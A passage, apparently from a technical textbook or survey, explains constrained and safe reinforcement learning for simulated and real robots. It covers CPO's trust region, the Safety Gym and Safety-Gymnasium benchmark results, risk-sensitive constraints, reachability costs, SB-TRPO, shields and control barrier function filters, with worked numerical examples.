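CPO keeps each policy change small by restricting it to a trust region, the set of policies whose average KL divergence from the current policy is at most δ. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. For a speed command with random noise of standard deviation σ, shifting the average command by Δ gives a divergence of Δ²/(2σ²). With δ = 0.01 and σ = 0.5 m/s, the average command can shift by about 0.07 m/s per update.

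CPO's update is then

maximise the average reward advantage
subject to J_C(π) + 1/(1 − γ) × average cost advantage ≤ d
and average KL divergence ≤ δ

A neural network has too many weights to solve this directly, so CPO approximates the first two lines as linear functions of the change in weights, x, and the third as a quadratic one:

maximise gᵀx subject to e + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ

Here g and b contain the rates at which return and cost change with each weight, and e is the current cost minus the limit. The matrix H measures how strongly a change in the weights alters the policy's behaviour.

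### An update with two weights

Take a network with just two weights, where both raise the return equally, so g = (1, 1), but only the first affects the cost, with b = (10, 0). Let H be the identity matrix and δ = 0.02, which limits the length of x to 0.2. The best update depends on how close the current cost is to the limit:

| Current cost compared with the limit | Update x | Predicted change in return | Predicted change in cost |
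|---|---|---|---|
| 5 below | (0.14, 0.14) | +0.28 | +1.4 |
| 1 below | (0.10, 0.17) | +0.27 | +1.0 |
| 1 above | (−0.10, 0.17) | +0.07 | −1.0 |
| 3 above | (−0.20, 0) | −0.20 | −2.0 |

When the policy is well below the limit, the constraint has no effect. When it is 1 below the limit, CPO uses all of the remaining allowance and gets almost the same return by changing the second weight more. When it is 1 above the limit, CPO first removes the excess, then uses the rest of the step to increase return.

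In the last row, no update within the trust region can bring the cost down to the limit. CPO then makes a recovery step, which ignores the return and lowers the cost as much as the trust region allows:

x = −√(2δ / (bᵀH⁻¹b)) · H⁻¹b

The solution also contains a multiplier for the cost, equivalent to λ, which is 0 in the first row, 0.04 in the second and 0.16 in the third. The Lagrangian rule would take several rounds to change λ this much, whereas CPO does it in one.

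Because these are approximations, CPO checks each proposed update against the recorded data and shrinks it until the estimated cost and divergence are acceptable. To leave some margin for error, Achiam and colleagues also trained a model to predict how likely the robot was to enter an unsafe state soon, and added this probability to the cost. The policy then had to keep this larger total within the limit.

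"Constrained Policy Optimization" tests CPO on a simple moving point, a four-legged robot and a humanoid, which had to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone or collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the constraint cost close to its limit throughout most of training, while the Lagrangian method often exceeded the limit or stayed too far below it. Fixed penalties did worst. When the four-legged robot ran in a circle, a penalty weight of 1 led to very high costs, and a weight of 5 produced a policy that never learned to earn any reward.

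### How much CPO's guarantee is worth

Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on how far the cost can exceed d after one update. The surrogate is wrong because the new policy visits different states, so the proof bounds that difference. For two policies, the error in the predicted cost is at most

2γε/(1 − γ)² × D

where D is the average difference between their action probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. The quantity ε is the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, of the new policy's actions in any state. A general inequality guarantees that D is at most √(δ/2) inside the trust region. Substituting this gives

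J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ)γε/(1 − γ)²

For typical values of δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, and with ε = 0.1, the second term is

0.141 × 0.99 × 0.1 / 0.0001 = 140

If the cost per step is at most 1, though, the discounted cost of an endless episode cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The theorem therefore allows a policy that is in collision at every step. For comparison, 25 unsafe steps spread evenly over an episode of 1,000 steps have a discounted cost of about 2.5.

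Reducing δ tightens the bound slowly because the added term scales with the square root of δ. Cutting that term from 140 to 1 would require a δ about 20,000 times smaller, and each update could then shift the robot's commands only 1/140 as far. Lowering the discount factor helps much more. At γ = 0.9, the same δ and ε add only 1.3, compared with a maximum possible cost of 10, but training then gives little weight to collisions more than about ten steps ahead.

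Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that would keep every policy within the limit if the first one is, but they note that its steps would be too small to be practical. CPO approximates this update with a faster one. CPO's bound assumes that the algorithm solves the update exactly, using true averages instead of estimates from a limited number of episodes. With normal settings, the theorem rules out almost no violations of the limit, so a designer who uses CPO is relying on its measured performance.

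### Safety Gym

In 2019, Ray and colleagues built *Safety Gym* to compare such methods on the same tasks. It has three simulated robots: Point, which can turn and move forwards or backwards; Car, which has two independently driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs and 12 joints. Each can be trained to reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons or push a box to a series of goals.

Five kinds of object can add to the cost:

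| Object | Description | The robot incurs a cost when it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | circle on the floor that does not block the robot | enters it |
| Vase | small, fragile block | touches or moves it |
| Pillar | fixed, solid obstacle | touches it |
| Button | button other than the current target | presses it |
| Gremlin | moving object | touches it |

Three robots, three tasks and two densities of obstacles make 18 environments. Another nine have no constraints, so researchers can check whether a robot can learn the task at all. The layout changes at random in every episode, which stops the policy from memorising one safe path. The simulator reports reward and cost separately, with a cost of 1 for each step with any unsafe contact. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and Ray and colleagues set the limit at an average cost of 25 per episode.

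They compared five methods, with three training runs each. The table gives averages over all 18 environments as a fraction of the score for ordinary PPO, which ignored the cost. "Excess cost" counts only cost above the limit at the end of training.

| Method | Return | Excess cost | Average cost per step during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
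| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The two Lagrangian methods removed nearly all the excess cost, while CPO left more than half of it. This contradicted the 2017 results, although Achiam had co-written both papers. Ray and colleagues concluded that errors in CPO's approximations kept it from meeting the limit, and that the new environments were harder than earlier ones. The Lagrangian methods also use approximations but enforced the limit fairly reliably.

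One likely reason is the same integral term that causes the oscillations. If a method repeatedly underestimates the cost of its updates, the measured cost stays above the limit and λ keeps growing until it offsets the error. CPO starts afresh at each update, so it can repeat the error. The 2019 tests also left out the model that had given CPO its safety margin, and the researchers tuned each method by hand and warn that they may not have found its best settings.

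The Lagrangian methods were safer than PPO, but in the nine environments with the most obstacles they obtained only 13% to 15% of its return. With Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian obtained no return, although PPO could teach the robot to walk and reach goals. These robots stayed within the limit largely because they failed to do the task.

### A second benchmark and better code

*Safety Gym* depended on software that its developers stopped updating after 2021. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt and extended *Safety Gym* in *Safety-Gymnasium*. They added a racing car and another four-legged robot, tasks with speed limits, more realistic camera images, and tasks for several agents at once. They also published a library, SafePO, with 16 algorithms.

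When they compared their version of CPO with OpenAI's original code, the average costs were very different. The limit was again 25.

| Task | CPO, OpenAI's code | CPO, SafePO |
|---|---|---|
| Car, buttons | 91 | 44 |
| Car, goals | 62 | 41 |
| Point, buttons | 75 | 40 |
| Point, goals | 50 | 28 |

The new version also earned less reward, considerably less in the two button tasks, so it may have been more cautious rather than simply better. Even so, CPO's poor results in 2019 probably came partly from its code and settings rather than from the method itself.

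Ji and colleagues report scores for 20 navigation tasks and six tasks in which a robot has to move forward without going too fast. The number of tasks in which each method met the limit was:

| Method | Navigation (of 20) | Speed limits (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 | 0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 14 | 5 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 8 | 4 |
| PPO with PID control of λ | 9 | 6 |
| CPO | 8 | 6 |

Speed limits are easier to meet because the robot can measure and control its own speed directly. In navigation, obstacles appear in random places, so the cost varies widely between episodes. PPO-Lagrangian met the limit most often in navigation, but sometimes earned little reward. When Doggo had to press buttons, for example, PPO-Lagrangian's cost was 3% of the limit and its reward was 1% of PPO's.

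In the same tests, PPO-Lagrangian had more episodes far above the limit, and more far below it, than CPO did. PID control reduced the share of episodes far above the limit, which supports the case for damping, even though PID control met the limit in fewer navigation tasks.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has tried to remove the delay in λ or to make each update safer. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, changed the shape of CPO's trust region so that it contains only safe policies. Their method, C-TRPO, measures the distance between policies with an added term that depends on how the expected cost changes. In theory, a policy that starts within the cost limit stays within it throughout training.

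In *SafeMPO*, Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler (2026) first search for a somewhat safer policy, without considering whether the network can represent it, then train the network to imitate that policy. They prove that repeating this process leads to the safe set, but individual updates don't have to stay within the limit, so policies can be unsafe during training. They report that even the simplest version matches or beats carefully tuned constrained methods. It is also more stable early in training, when the policy has not yet learned where the limits lie.

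*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) keeps the ordinary update for λ but adds an immediate correction whenever the cost exceeds the limit. The correction depends on how sensitive the cost is to changes in the network's weights. If the excess is E and the cost changes at a rate of m per unit of movement in the steepest direction, the nearest policy that meets the limit is about E/m away. When E is 10, that distance is 0.1 if m is 100 and 0.5 if m is 20. An algorithm that does not use m may overshoot in the first case and recover too slowly in the second.

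CSPO therefore uses an effective weight of

λ + αE/m²

The extra term is zero within the limit, so it doesn't change which policy is best. The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the excess the correction is meant to remove at once. Belouadah and colleagues used 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for tasks with speed limits, where they expected violations to be larger and more sudden.

CSPO was compared with 11 other methods, using five runs of ten million steps each. For each navigation task, the table shows the return followed by the cost, again with a cost limit of 25.

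| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PID control | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goals | 23.8 / 23.7 | 21.8 / 22.0 | 6.4 / 25.1 | 22.6 / 26.9 |
| Point, buttons | 10.2 / 24.4 | 9.1 / 24.1 | 1.4 / 24.0 | 7.0 / 25.0 |
| Car, goals | 27.1 / 24.0 | 27.7 / 26.8 | 6.2 / 24.6 | 26.7 / 27.4 |
| Car, buttons | 0.7 / 23.4 | 0.5 / 25.8 | −1.4 / 32.7 | 0.9 / 33.3 |

CSPO met the limit in all four tasks. Its return was higher than PPO-Lagrangian's, but the difference was within the margin of error. In one speed-limit task with a simulated running robot, another method's return was over 40% higher than CSPO's, and it also stayed within the limit. C-TRPO's cost was within the limit for Point with goals, at 24.8, but exceeded it in the other three navigation tasks, at between 28 and 35, so its theoretical guarantee did not fully hold in practice.

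CSPO mainly improves on PPO-Lagrangian by recovering faster. In all nine tasks, it took less time to bring the average cost back down after it rose above the limit. When the Point robot had to reach goals, CSPO took 3.1 rounds of 20,000 steps instead of 7.1, or about 60 episodes instead of 140. It had fewer violations in seven of the nine tasks, but more when Point had to press buttons (104 compared with 83). A related method with a quadratic penalty recovered faster than CSPO in three of the speed-limit tasks.

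The best methods now improve on the 2019 results by meeting the limit while earning a useful return in several navigation tasks. Pressing buttons with the simulated car remains almost unsolved, since every method that met the limit scored below 1. The correction also depends on estimates of how changes to the network's weights affect the cost, and Belouadah and colleagues warn that these estimates can be noisy when unsafe events are rare. In obstacle avoidance, this problem grows as the robot gets safer. All these tests were in simulation.

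### Twenty-five unsafe steps

A method that meets the limit perfectly still allows contact. An average cost of 25 per episode means the robot touches or enters something it should avoid in 2.5% of its steps. A delivery robot that ran 50 such episodes a day would take 1,250 unsafe steps while satisfying its constraint.

The limit is also not far below the cost some robots incur without any constraint. In Ji and colleagues' tests, ordinary PPO had an average cost of about 48 when Point had to reach goals, so meeting the limit roughly halves the contact. When Doggo had to push a box, PPO's cost was about 33, so a reduction of a quarter was enough to meet the limit.

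An average also doesn't show how unevenly the unsafe steps are spread. In *Saute RL*'s car task, the policies trained with PID control had an average cost of 13.7, but in a tenth of episodes the cost was at least 48. Belouadah and colleagues report interquartile means, which show even less of this variation because they leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results.

A designer can choose a lower limit, but this reduces return. At a limit of zero, the measured cost can never be below the limit, so the standard rule can raise λ but never lower it. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) introduces a separate method for that case.

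## Constraints on every step and on rare outcomes

Suppose a robot completes 24 episodes without contact and then spends 625 steps pressed against an obstacle in the 25th. At ten steps a second, that is about a minute, during which it may have pinned someone to a wall. Its average cost is 25 per episode, the same as that of a robot that brushes something for 25 steps in every episode, and both meet the usual *Safety Gym* limit.

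A controller can meet a safety limit on average and still exceed it in many individual episodes. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, trained a simulated car to reach goals in *Safety Gym* with at most 10% unsafe steps. PPO-Lagrangian met this limit with an average of 9.8%, but 47 of 100 test episodes exceeded it. A designer who cares about individual episodes can limit the worst outcomes, the probability of any violation, or the danger at each step.

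### The worst few episodes

The conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean cost of the worst fraction α of episodes, tells the two robots apart. With α at 4%, it is 625 for the first robot and 25 for the second. A standard formula for it is

CVaR_α = minimum over η of [ η + (1/α) × average of max(0, C − η) ]

C is an episode's total cost, and the best η is the cost that only a fraction α of episodes exceed. During training, the algorithm estimates η from recent episodes and lowers the probability of actions that led to costs above it. The other episodes don't count toward the average. If α is 2%, only two episodes in a batch of 100 count, so the estimate varies a lot from batch to batch.

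Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, use the mean and spread of all the episodes instead. Their aim is to keep the probability that C exceeds a limit d below δ. Cantelli's inequality states that a quantity with standard deviation s exceeds its mean by x or more with a probability of at most s²/(s² + x²), whatever its distribution. If m is the mean cost, setting x = d − m gives a sufficient condition:

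m + s√(1/δ − 1) ≤ d

When δ is 2%, the square root is 7, so the mean must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. With a limit of 25 and a mean of 11, the standard deviation can be at most 2. The robot that always has a cost of 25 just passes, because its standard deviation is zero. The robot with one terrible episode has a standard deviation of 122 and fails by a wide margin.

Policy-gradient methods need a quantity that adds up step by step, and the variance of an episode's total cost, C, does not. Tangri and Calliess solve this by giving the policy its cost so far, y, as an extra input. Without discounting, they then assign c² + 2yc to a step with cost c. If the robot has a cost of 3 and incurs 1 more, they assign 1 + 6 = 7 to that step, which is 4² − 3². Over an episode, these amounts add up to C², and the variance is the average of C² minus m², where m is the average of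 C. Their method, Canary, uses this calculation in a CPO-style update.

Canary was tested on three simulated tasks, with 30 training runs per task. In one task, a robot had to get past hazardous areas to reach a goal, and its total cost was allowed to exceed 100 in at most 2% of episodes. The table shows averages over the second half of training.

| Method | Type of limit | Episodes over the limit | Training runs that met the 2% target | Reward |
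|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | none | 51.2% | 0% | 69.0 |
| CPO | probability | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| CPPO | CVaR | 4.5% | 47% | 7.3 |
| CVaR-CPO | CVaR | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| Canary | Cantelli | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |

Canary had the fewest violations in all three tasks, but on this task it earned the least reward and met the target no more often than CVaR-CPO. The condition is so strict that none of Canary's runs here satisfied it, though most still stayed below 2%.

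Assuming a normal distribution, as the WCSAC algorithm does, would be far less strict but can be badly wrong. For a task in which a four-legged robot had a limited battery, Tangri and Calliess calculated that a normal distribution with the same mean and spread would give a violation rate of about one in a billion, but the measured rate was 0.2%.

The Cantelli estimate is also stable only if costs are common. Its relative noise grows in proportion to 1/f, where f is the fraction of episodes with any cost, compared with 1/α for CVaR. This is a large advantage when f is 80% and α is 2%, but most of that advantage disappears for a robot that touches something in one episode out of 30.

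### The probability of any violation

For a collision with a person, the total cost may matter less than whether it happens at all. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, require the robot to stay safe for a whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ. They derive how this probability changes with the network's weights θ:

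gradient of Pr(safe) = average of [ G × Σ ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) ]

Each term ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) is the change in weights that makes the action taken at step t more probable. G is 1 if the robot stayed safe throughout the episode and 0 otherwise, so the update reinforces every action in a safe episode and leaves the weights unchanged after an unsafe one. An ordinary policy gradient credits an action only with rewards that come after it, but here a collision at step 5 sets G to 0, so later actions are not reinforced even if they were safe.

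A second version learns more from each episode. It weights each action by the estimated probability of staying safe from then on, as long as the robot has been safe so far, so if the robot crashes at step 80, the actions before the crash still contribute. Chen and colleagues prove that these weights vary less than the all-or-nothing ones.

The multiplier λ follows the usual rule, with each episode counted as either safe or unsafe.

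A designer could instead use an ordinary CMDP and limit the expected number of unsafe steps to δ, which also caps the probability of a collision. This can be stricter than necessary: if each collision lasts ten steps, a limit of 0.01 unsafe steps permits a collision in only one episode out of 1,000, even if the designer would accept one in 100. Chen and colleagues show that this strictness lowers the return by at most about λ*δ for long episodes, where λ* is the multiplier that solves the CMDP with the cost expressed as a fraction of steps. The loss is therefore small where safety is easy to achieve. The result assumes that the network can represent any policy.

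### A budget for each episode

*Saute RL* applies the limit to each episode separately. The policy receives the share of its safety budget that remains, z, as an extra input. Leaving out discounting, z starts at 1 and changes by

z ← z − c/d

With a budget of 25, a robot that has taken ten unsafe steps has z = 0.6. If z falls below zero, a large fixed penalty replaces the reward at every later step. As the penalty grows without limit, the best policy has zero probability of exceeding the budget, provided that some policy can achieve this.

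This rules out the episode with 625 unsafe steps but still allows 25 in every episode. With a budget of zero, there is no remaining budget to track, so the method amounts to a large penalty from the first unsafe step onwards.

### A multiplier for each starting state

Some episodes are harder than others. Suppose a car starts half its episodes far from an obstacle, with an expected cost of 0, and half close to one, with an expected cost of 50. A single multiplier is updated using the average cost, 25, so it stops rising if that average is within the limit.

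Ma and colleagues give every starting state s its own multiplier λ(s), which a neural network supplies. Training seeks the policy and multipliers that balance

average over s of [ return(s) − λ(s) × (cost(s) − d) ]

The multiplier for the close start now keeps rising until the cost from there falls to 25. If the car is too close to stop, the multiplier rises indefinitely. A large λ(s) therefore suggests that no policy can meet the limit from that state. In one test episode, moving blocks came close to the robot and λ exceeded 2, the threshold above which Ma and colleagues treated it as infinite. The robot turned and waited until the blocks had moved away, and λ then fell.

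In the car task, the method had an unsafe rate of 6.1%, and 8 of 100 test episodes exceeded 10%, compared with 47 for PPO-Lagrangian. But its reward was lower, at 7.5 compared with 11.0. When a different robot had to press buttons, 3 episodes exceeded the limit, compared with 52 to 73 for the other constrained methods, and its reward was again the lowest.

Ma and colleagues argue that separate multipliers can also raise the return. The return did rise in three tasks with speed limits, but this can't be a general advantage of the stricter constraint. If the limit can be met from every start, a policy that meets it from each one also meets it on average, so the best such policy can't have a higher return than the best policy under an average limit. The stricter constraint still limits only the expected cost from each start, so a rare episode can exceed the limit.

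### Charging for a crash before it happens

All these methods can use a cost that begins at contact, after the robot has left the viability kernel. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory, provides an earlier signal. Let h(x) be negative in safe states and positive in unsafe ones. The reachability value V(x) is the worst value of h that the robot will meet from state x if it acts as well as possible:

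V(x) = max( h(x), minimum over actions of V(next state) )

An ordinary value function adds up future rewards, whereas this one takes only the worst future value of h. For the robot that brakes at 2 m/s², let h be minus its clearance in metres. At 2 m/s and 0.9 m from the wall, h is −0.9, which looks safe. But the robot needs 1 m to stop, so V is +0.1, the distance by which it would overshoot.

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used such a value as the cost for a car that had to swerve round a stationary obstacle on a slippery road. Braking from 15 m/s there takes about 38 m. The policy controlled only the steering, and a separate controller regulated the speed. The function h covered both overlap with the obstacle and loss of stability, because a swerve that avoids the obstacle can still end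 in a skid.

Calculating V exactly is impractical with this many variables, so the researchers learned it from recorded driving. Five professional drivers made more than 300 avoidance runs, which gave about 4.4 million samples after the researchers added mirrored and shifted copies. The cost was zero when V was negative and rose to 1 as V increased. A PID-controlled multiplier kept the total discounted cost below a limit of 1.

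They compared three versions in simulation over ten random seeds:

| Cost | Multiplier | Free of collisions | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability value | PID | 100% | 100% |
| Present danger only | PID | 100% | 70% |
| Reachability value | Standard | 100% | 90% |

These results do not show whether the reachability cost prevents collisions, because no version had any. The reachability cost did improve the rest of the manoeuvre. A run counted as reaching the goal only if the car also stayed on the road and did not turn too far.

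The learned policy and a conventional planner both avoided the obstacle on a real car travelling at about 15 m/s with electronic stability control off. The policy's peak turning rate was 15.5 degrees per second, compared with 32.1 for the planner. Jiang and colleagues also report a larger safety margin for the policy, but part of this comparison uses the same learned V that guided the policy's training. If V is wrong in a given situation, both the cost and that margin will be wrong too.

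### Limiting the worst moment of a flight

A total cost is a poor measure of danger when a single bad moment is a crash. Tan and colleagues, whose drones flew among cylinders, therefore constrained a smooth version of the maximum:

(1/κ) × ln( average over steps of exp(κ·c_t) )

This is close to the average of the step costs c_t when κ is small and close to the highest when κ is large. With κ at 20, a 300-step flight with one step of cost 1 and no other costs scores 0.71, compared with an ordinary average of 0.003. The cost of a step is about 1 at a cylinder's surface and 0.35 at a clearance of 26 cm. It is capped at 2 so that deep collisions don't dominate training.

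Tan and colleagues tested how well the measure separated flights with collisions from flights without. It scored 0.998 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the total cost scored 0.697. This weakness affected a rival method that limited the total cost. The method reached the goal in 10.3% of flights with a limit of 5, and collided in 92.8% with a limit of 40.

With the smooth-maximum constraint, the drone reached its goal in all 10,240 test flights and collided in 0.44% of them, or about 45. With a fixed clearance penalty, it had no collisions in the same tests, so the constraint did not make the drone safer there. The constraint did let it fly more directly, with a task cost 31% lower. In denser scenes, the constrained drone reached 99% of its goals, compared with 58.3% for the drone with the fixed penalty. A flight could count as reaching its goal even if the drone hit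 an obstacle, and in the worst 5% of the constrained drone's flights in these scenes, its path cut at least 19 cm into a cylinder.

The drone also exceeded its own constraint, with an average score of 0.57 in the tests against a limit of 0.35 during training. All the test routes had an obstacle in the way, which may explain part of the difference. The collision rate is also too low for a physical drone, because the simulator counted a collision only when the drone's centre entered a cylinder. A real drone with external motion tracking flew 11 of 12 legs of a circuit clear of obstacles, but passed 8 cm inside an obstacle's boundary on the other leg.

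### When the limit is zero

Setting the limit of an ordinary CMDP to zero forbids all unsafe steps in theory. Wagner and colleagues explain why the standard methods then tend to become either unsafe or useless. The Lagrange multiplier can no longer fall, so the result depends heavily on its starting value and how fast it rises. The policy keeps colliding if the multiplier stays small and remains too cautious if it grows large.

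CPO has a different problem. With a limit of zero, it can spend most of training on recovery steps, which ignore the reward.

In their small example, a robot first decides whether to enter a corridor. Inside, one action risks a collision and the other leads safely to a reward. The best policy always enters and always takes the safe action, so it has no cost. Suppose an untrained robot enters half the time and chooses at random inside. CPO can lower the cost by choosing the safe action more often or by entering less often. It never makes entering more probable, because entering more often adds cost as long as there is any chance of the risky action inside. The robot therefore never earns more than half the available return, even after it learns to act safely in the corridor.

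Wagner and colleagues' method, SB-TRPO, asks for only part of the possible cost reduction at each update:

maximise return subject to new cost ≤ old cost − β × (old cost − lowest reachable cost)

The lowest reachable cost is the lowest an update can achieve within the trust region. The safety bias, β, lies between 0 and 1. If the cost is 20 and an update could lower it to 16, a β of 0.75 requires a reduction of 3, and the update can raise the return as long as it meets that requirement. In the corridor example, an update can therefore make the action inside the corridor safer without driving the robot out. When β is 1, the rule is essentially CPO.

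In practice, the algorithm calculates two updates, Δ_r, which is best for the reward, and Δ_c, which is best for the cost. It then mixes them:

Δ = (1 − μ)Δ_r + μΔ_c

It chooses the smallest μ that gives the required reduction. If Δ_r would raise the cost by 2 and Δ_c would lower it by 4, a reduction of 3 needs μ = 5/6, since 2/6 − 20/6 = −3. If Δ_r already lowers the cost enough, μ is zero.

Wagner and colleagues prove that with exact updates and finitely many states and actions, the cost converges to the lowest possible value. If β is below 1, the return also converges to the best possible at that cost. For the practical version, they prove only that a small enough step lowers the cost, and that it also raises the return if lowering the cost does not itself reduce the return.

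They trained each method five times for 20 million steps with a limit of zero. The table shows the percentage of episodes without a violation, followed by the "safe reward", an average return that counts every episode with a violation as 0.

| Task | SB-TRPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, circle | 99% / 7.5 | 86% / 7.5 | 81% / 11 | 99% / 0.96 |
| Point, push | 79% / 0.33 | 59% / −0.29 | 78% / −0.49 | 77% / −1.2 |
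| Car, push | 71% / 0.38 | 65% / −0.13 | 89% / −0.19 | 93% / −1.3 |
| Point, goals | 68% / 1.6 | 47% / 1.3 | 79% / 0.09 | 86% / −1.3 |
| Car, goals | 66% / 1.4 | 45% / 1.2 | 75% / 0.23 | 82% / −0.73 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 100% / 860 | 58% / 510 | 60% / 72 | 100% / 880 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 98% / 48 | 57% / 18 | 33% / 1.3 | 99% / −3.8 |

SB-TRPO was the only one of these four methods with a positive safe reward in all seven tasks and no safety violations in more than half of its episodes. CPO was often safer, but its safe reward was negative in five tasks, meaning it hardly did the task. Raising β from 0.6 to 0.9 made SB-TRPO safer and lowered its reward almost in proportion.

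SB-TRPO's obstacle-avoidance results were disappointing in the goal-reaching tasks. About a third of its episodes still contained a violation, and the average cost was 18 per episode, not far below the usual limit of 25, although the target was zero. Loosening the limit to 15 for the other methods made them less safe in the easier tasks for little extra reward. In the harder tasks, they gained a modest amount of reward but became clearly less safe.

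### Zero in a finite sample

Algorithms have to estimate a policy's true cost from samples. SB-TRPO uses 20,000 steps per update, or about 20 episodes of 1,000 steps. A policy that collides in 1% of episodes has an 82% chance of completing 20 episodes without a collision. The estimated cost is then zero, so the update is based only on reward and may make collisions more likely. If exactly one episode contains a collision, the estimated collision rate is 5%, and that episode is the only evidence of what went wrong.

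The normally distributed noise in the policies' commands also gives every command some probability, however small. If an extreme command could cause a crash, the true probability of a crash during training is above zero. On the Hopper's speed limit, for example, SB-TRPO's rate of clean episodes rounds to 100%, but its average cost was still above zero, at 0.00028.

A measured cost of zero therefore means that no violation occurred in the sampled episodes, and establishing a lower violation rate requires more episodes. Wagner and colleagues think rare costs and noisy estimates partly explain why no method came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks. They recommend combining SB-TRPO with safeguards that operate while the robot is in use.

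## Safety filters that correct the policy's action

The training methods covered so far make collisions rarer, but the trained policy can still choose a dangerous action. A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors to stop such actions. At each step, the filter uses a model of the robot and its surroundings to check whether the policy's chosen action could lead to danger. If the action is safe, the robot executes it unchanged. Otherwise, the robot executes a safe replacement, usually the one closest to the original.

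The filter needs only the policy's output, so it works with any neural network. It can also be simpler than the policy, because keeping a robot safe is generally easier than controlling it well, as Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) note in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*. Recovery policies work similarly but rely on a network that has learned to predict collisions. The filters in this section calculate the danger from a model, so they can guarantee safety as long as the model is right.

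### Shields

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to build a filter from written rules. The designer uses temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "in the next step", to state what must never happen. The designer also supplies an abstraction, a coarse finite-state model that allows for everything the environment might do.

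One example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. When its valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second, and up to 1 litre per second may flow out at any time. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve has to stay in each position for at least three seconds. A program models the problem as a 602-state game between the controller and the environment, and finds every state from which the controller can obey these rules forever, whatever the environment does. The safety filter, called a shield, then blocks any action that might lead out of this set.

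Opening the valve at 94 litres could fill the tank, because water would flow in for at least three seconds and could add 6 litres. The shield therefore keeps the valve closed above 93 litres. When the level is low, it keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because up to 3 litres could flow out before a closed valve may open again.

In a simulated driving task, the car moved 3 pixels and could turn at most 7.5 degrees per step. The shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. A car heading straight at a wall needs about 23 pixels to turn parallel to it, so 60 pixels gives enough warning. Computing the shield took two seconds. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than an unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training.

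The guarantee holds only if the environment behaves as the abstraction allows. If water could flow into the tank at 3 litres per second, opening the valve when the tank holds 93 litres could make it overflow.

### Control barrier functions

A robot's position and speed vary continuously, and a control barrier function can deal with them without a finite list of states. The designer chooses a function h(x) that is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The filter then allows only actions that satisfy

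rate of change of h ≥ −αh

where the gain α is a positive number. The robot may approach the boundary quickly from far away, but only slowly from nearby, and at the boundary it may not go any further. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, prove that a robot that starts in the safe set and always satisfies a condition of this kind never leaves it.

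Suppose a robot must keep a clearance of 0.5 m from a wall, and the policy sets its speed directly. Then h = d − 0.5, where d is the current clearance in metres. If the robot drives towards the wall at speed v, h falls at the same rate, so the condition becomes

v ≤ α(d − 0.5)

With a gain of 1 per second and a clearance of 1.5 m, the speed limit is 1 m/s. If the policy outputs 2 m/s, the filter reduces it to 1 m/s. The limit falls to 0.5 m/s at a clearance of 1 m and to 0.1 m/s at 0.6 m, so the robot slows gradually and never crosses the 0.5 m line.

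Now suppose the sensor overestimates the clearance by 0.3 m. When the true clearance is 1.5 m, the filter receives 1.8 m and allows 1.3 m/s. It lets the robot move forward until the measured clearance is 0.5 m, when the true clearance is 0.2 m. The robot breaks its constraint even though the filter works as designed. The designer can allow for an error of up to 0.3 m by raising the required clearance to 0.8 m. The robot then stays 0.8 m from the wall even when the sensor is accurate, so it may be unable to use narrow passages.

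The filter also has to run often enough. With ten checks a second, the robot covers at most a tenth of the remaining distance to the 0.5 m line between checks. A robot allowed to drive at 1 m/s when it is 1.5 m from the wall will hit the wall before the next check if the filter runs only once every two seconds.

#### The general quadratic programme

In general, a robot's state x changes at a rate of f(x) + g(x)u, where f describes how it changes without any command and g describes the effect of the action u. At each step, the filter solves

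minimise ‖u − u_policy‖²
subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x)
and u within the motors' limits

The gradient ∇h(x) gives the direction in which h increases fastest. The optimisation problem is a quadratic programme, meaning that the quantity to minimise is quadratic and the constraints are linear in u. A computer can usually solve it quickly. Each further obstacle can add another constraint. If the policy in the example requests 2 m/s towards the wall and 1 m/s sideways, the solution is 1 m/s towards the wall and 1 m/s sideways, because only the speed towards the wall has to change.

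#### Limited braking

The example assumes that the robot can change its speed instantly. On a real robot, the motors apply a force and the speed takes time to respond. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that some states then satisfy the distance constraint but inevitably lead to a violation. These states are outside the viability kernel.

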